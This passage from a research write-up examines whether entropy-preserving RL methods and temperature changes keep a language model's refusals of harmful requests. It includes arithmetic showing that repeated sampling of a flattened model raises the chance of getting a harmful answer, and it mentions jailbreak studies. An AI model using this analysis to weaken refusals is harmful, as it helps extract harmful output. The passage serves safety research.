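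Training on commonsense questions probably does little to preserve refusal directly, because a model almost never refuses them and training therefore has few refusals to reinforce. It could help indirectly by keeping the model from adapting too narrowly to mathematics. Adding harmful requests and rewarding refusals would be more direct and might well work, but that is ordinary safety training, so its success wouldn't show whether preserving entropy preserves refusal.

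#### Interpolation with an earlier checkpoint

Interpolation mixes the parameters of the trained model with those of its reference model:

θ = θ_ref + λ (θ_trained − θ_ref)

The interpolated model is the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Interpolation undoes part of the change in the parameters, so it affects every prompt, unlike a penalty on training prompts.

If the log-odds of refusal changed in proportion to the parameters, a λ of 0.5 would halve the change caused by training. For example, if training lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 63%, a shift of −2.4 in log-odds, the mixed model would refuse 85% of the time. It would also lose some of what it learned in mathematics, so the method is worthwhile only if refusals recover faster than accuracy falls.

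The closest result comes from Zhou and Li, who blended layers in their Countdown model. This did not reduce accuracy, but it recovered less than a fifth of the lost coverage. They did not test harmful requests.

### What the comparisons measured

The table lists where each method acts and what the studies described here tested.

| Method | Where it acts | What the studies tested | Harmful requests? |
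|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Responses to training prompts | Mathematics, coding, instruction following, tool use, medicine, physics | No |
| REPO and ADAPO | Responses to training prompts | Mathematics, tool use | No |
| Clip-Higher | Unlikely tokens in correct responses to training prompts | Mathematics, coding, instruction following, tool use, medicine, physics | No |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | High-covariance tokens in responses to training prompts | Mathematics, coding, instruction following; medicine and physics for KL-Cov | No |
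| Positive-Advantage Reweighting | Tokens in correct responses to training prompts | Mathematics, coding, instruction following | No |
| KL penalty | Responses to training prompts | Mathematics, general skills, safety | Yes |
| HEAL | Responses to target problems and commonsense questions | Medicine, physics, coding, mathematics | No |
| Interpolation | Model parameters, so all prompts | Arithmetic puzzles | No |

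The KL penalty is the only method here with safety results, and the studies compared earlier don't isolate its effect on refusals.

Researchers could fill some of these gaps without designing a new training method, because several studies used models that had already learned to refuse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* varied the clipping limits when training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and Liu and colleagues used HEAL on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Repeating these runs and sampling responses to harmful requests at each checkpoint would show whether runs with more entropy keep more refusals.

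The entropy-bonus experiments in *Revisiting Entropy* would be especially useful to repeat. They used coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, so one run deliberately made the collapse worse. Across these runs, the variety of word sequences in the model's responses tracked entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. If entropy controls rare refusals, their frequency should also rise and fall with entropy across the runs. The runs would probably also differ in their distance from the reference model, so researchers would need to measure that distance on the harmful prompts too.

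### Would more entropy help or hurt?

Entropy-preserving methods could stop sharpening before it eliminates minority refusals. An entropy bonus during mathematics training helped maintain prompt entropy on IF-Eval. The effect may therefore extend to other prompts, although prompt entropy is weak evidence about responses.

The argument against them is that entropy doesn't favour refusal over compliance. If a method raises entropy above its starting level, as Clip-Higher and DAPO sometimes did, it could make compliance more common on prompts where refusal was nearly certain. Flattening is the opposite of sharpening, and the same formula describes it with a power below 1:

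| Refusal share before | After flattening, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

If the model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, someone who asks ten times has about a 10% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. After flattening, the chance is 62%.

The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts with probability 0.99 and the other ten with probability 0.05. Its average refusal rate is 89.6%. Sharpening raises the average to 90.0% but almost eliminates refusals on those ten prompts. Flattening lowers the average to 83.6% but makes refusals on the same ten almost four times as common. A benchmark that reports only the average would therefore make entropy collapse look safer.

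Flattening may be especially risky if compliant responses are more varied than refusals. Shen and colleagues found that, in responses to jailbreaks, tokens acknowledging a risk had the lowest entropy and tokens signalling willingness to help had the highest. Suppose "I" begins 95% of responses and leads to a refusal, while five other openings have a probability of 1% each and lead to compliance. Flattening with a = 0.5 then lowers the refusal share from 95% to 66%. If a single compliant opening had the whole 5%, the refusal share would fall only to 81%.

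This risk is greatest when a bonus is applied directly to harmful prompts, as in Shen and colleagues' reversed-reward runs, where resistance to attacks fell. An entropy bonus applied to mathematics problems affects responses to harmful prompts only through shared parameters, so its effect could be much smaller or even opposite.

### Restoring entropy with temperature

Developers can also raise entropy after training by sampling at a higher temperature. This changes no parameters, so they can use it to test how much of a drop in refusals comes from low entropy alone.

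Models trained with reasoning RL solve more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but fewer over many attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, for instance, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. To investigate why, Yue and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, then raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's.

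The trained model solved slightly more problems over many attempts than it had at a temperature of 0.6, but still fewer than the base model. Yue and colleagues conclude that lower entropy contributes to the narrower range but doesn't fully explain it. Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment is consistent with this, since higher temperatures recovered only part of the lost coverage.

This is good evidence that restoring average entropy does not undo training, but it doesn't rule out that entropy collapse matters during training. Low entropy early on could stop a model from sampling certain solutions, and later updates could then make them even less likely. Raising the temperature after training would not reverse those updates. Matching the base model's average entropy also doesn't restore the original uncertainty at each token, so some token choices could end up more random than in the base model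 and others less.

The same test could help explain a loss of refusals. Raising the temperature by a factor of T divides the log-odds between two opening tokens by T. If training had only doubled all log-odds, doubling the temperature would restore every refusal share exactly. The table compares this case with a general shift towards compliance and with a collapse that affects only the wording of responses. It assumes that refusing and complying have one opening token each, and that matching average entropy requires doubling the temperature.

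| What training did | Refusal shares before training | After training | After doubling the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened every choice, a = 2 | 0.30 and 0.95 | 0.16 and 0.997 | 0.30 and 0.95 |
| Shifted log-odds of refusal by −0.85 | 0.30 and 0.95 | 0.16 and 0.89 | 0.30 and 0.74 |
| Reduced only variety in wording | 0.30 and 0.95 | 0.30 and 0.95 | 0.40 and 0.81 |

On the prompt that the model originally refused 30% of the time, a higher temperature restores the refusal share whether sharpening or a shift lowered it. A test that uses only rarely refused prompts could therefore seem to confirm the entropy hypothesis when it is false. The prompt originally refused 95% of the time distinguishes the two explanations, because a higher temperature restores the original share after sharpening but makes refusals even rarer after a shift.

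A higher temperature also can't turn a minority refusal share into a majority in this two-token model. If training lowered the share from 0.7 to 0.3, raising the temperature could bring it close to 0.5 but not above it. Raising it above 0.5 would require changing the model or the prompt.

Researchers could compare the trained model at a higher temperature with an interpolated model that has the same entropy on the harmful prompts. They would need to count refusals directly, because a judge might record an incoherent high-temperature response as harmless. If the interpolated model's refusal rates were closer to the original model's, closeness to the reference model would explain preserved refusal better than entropy would.
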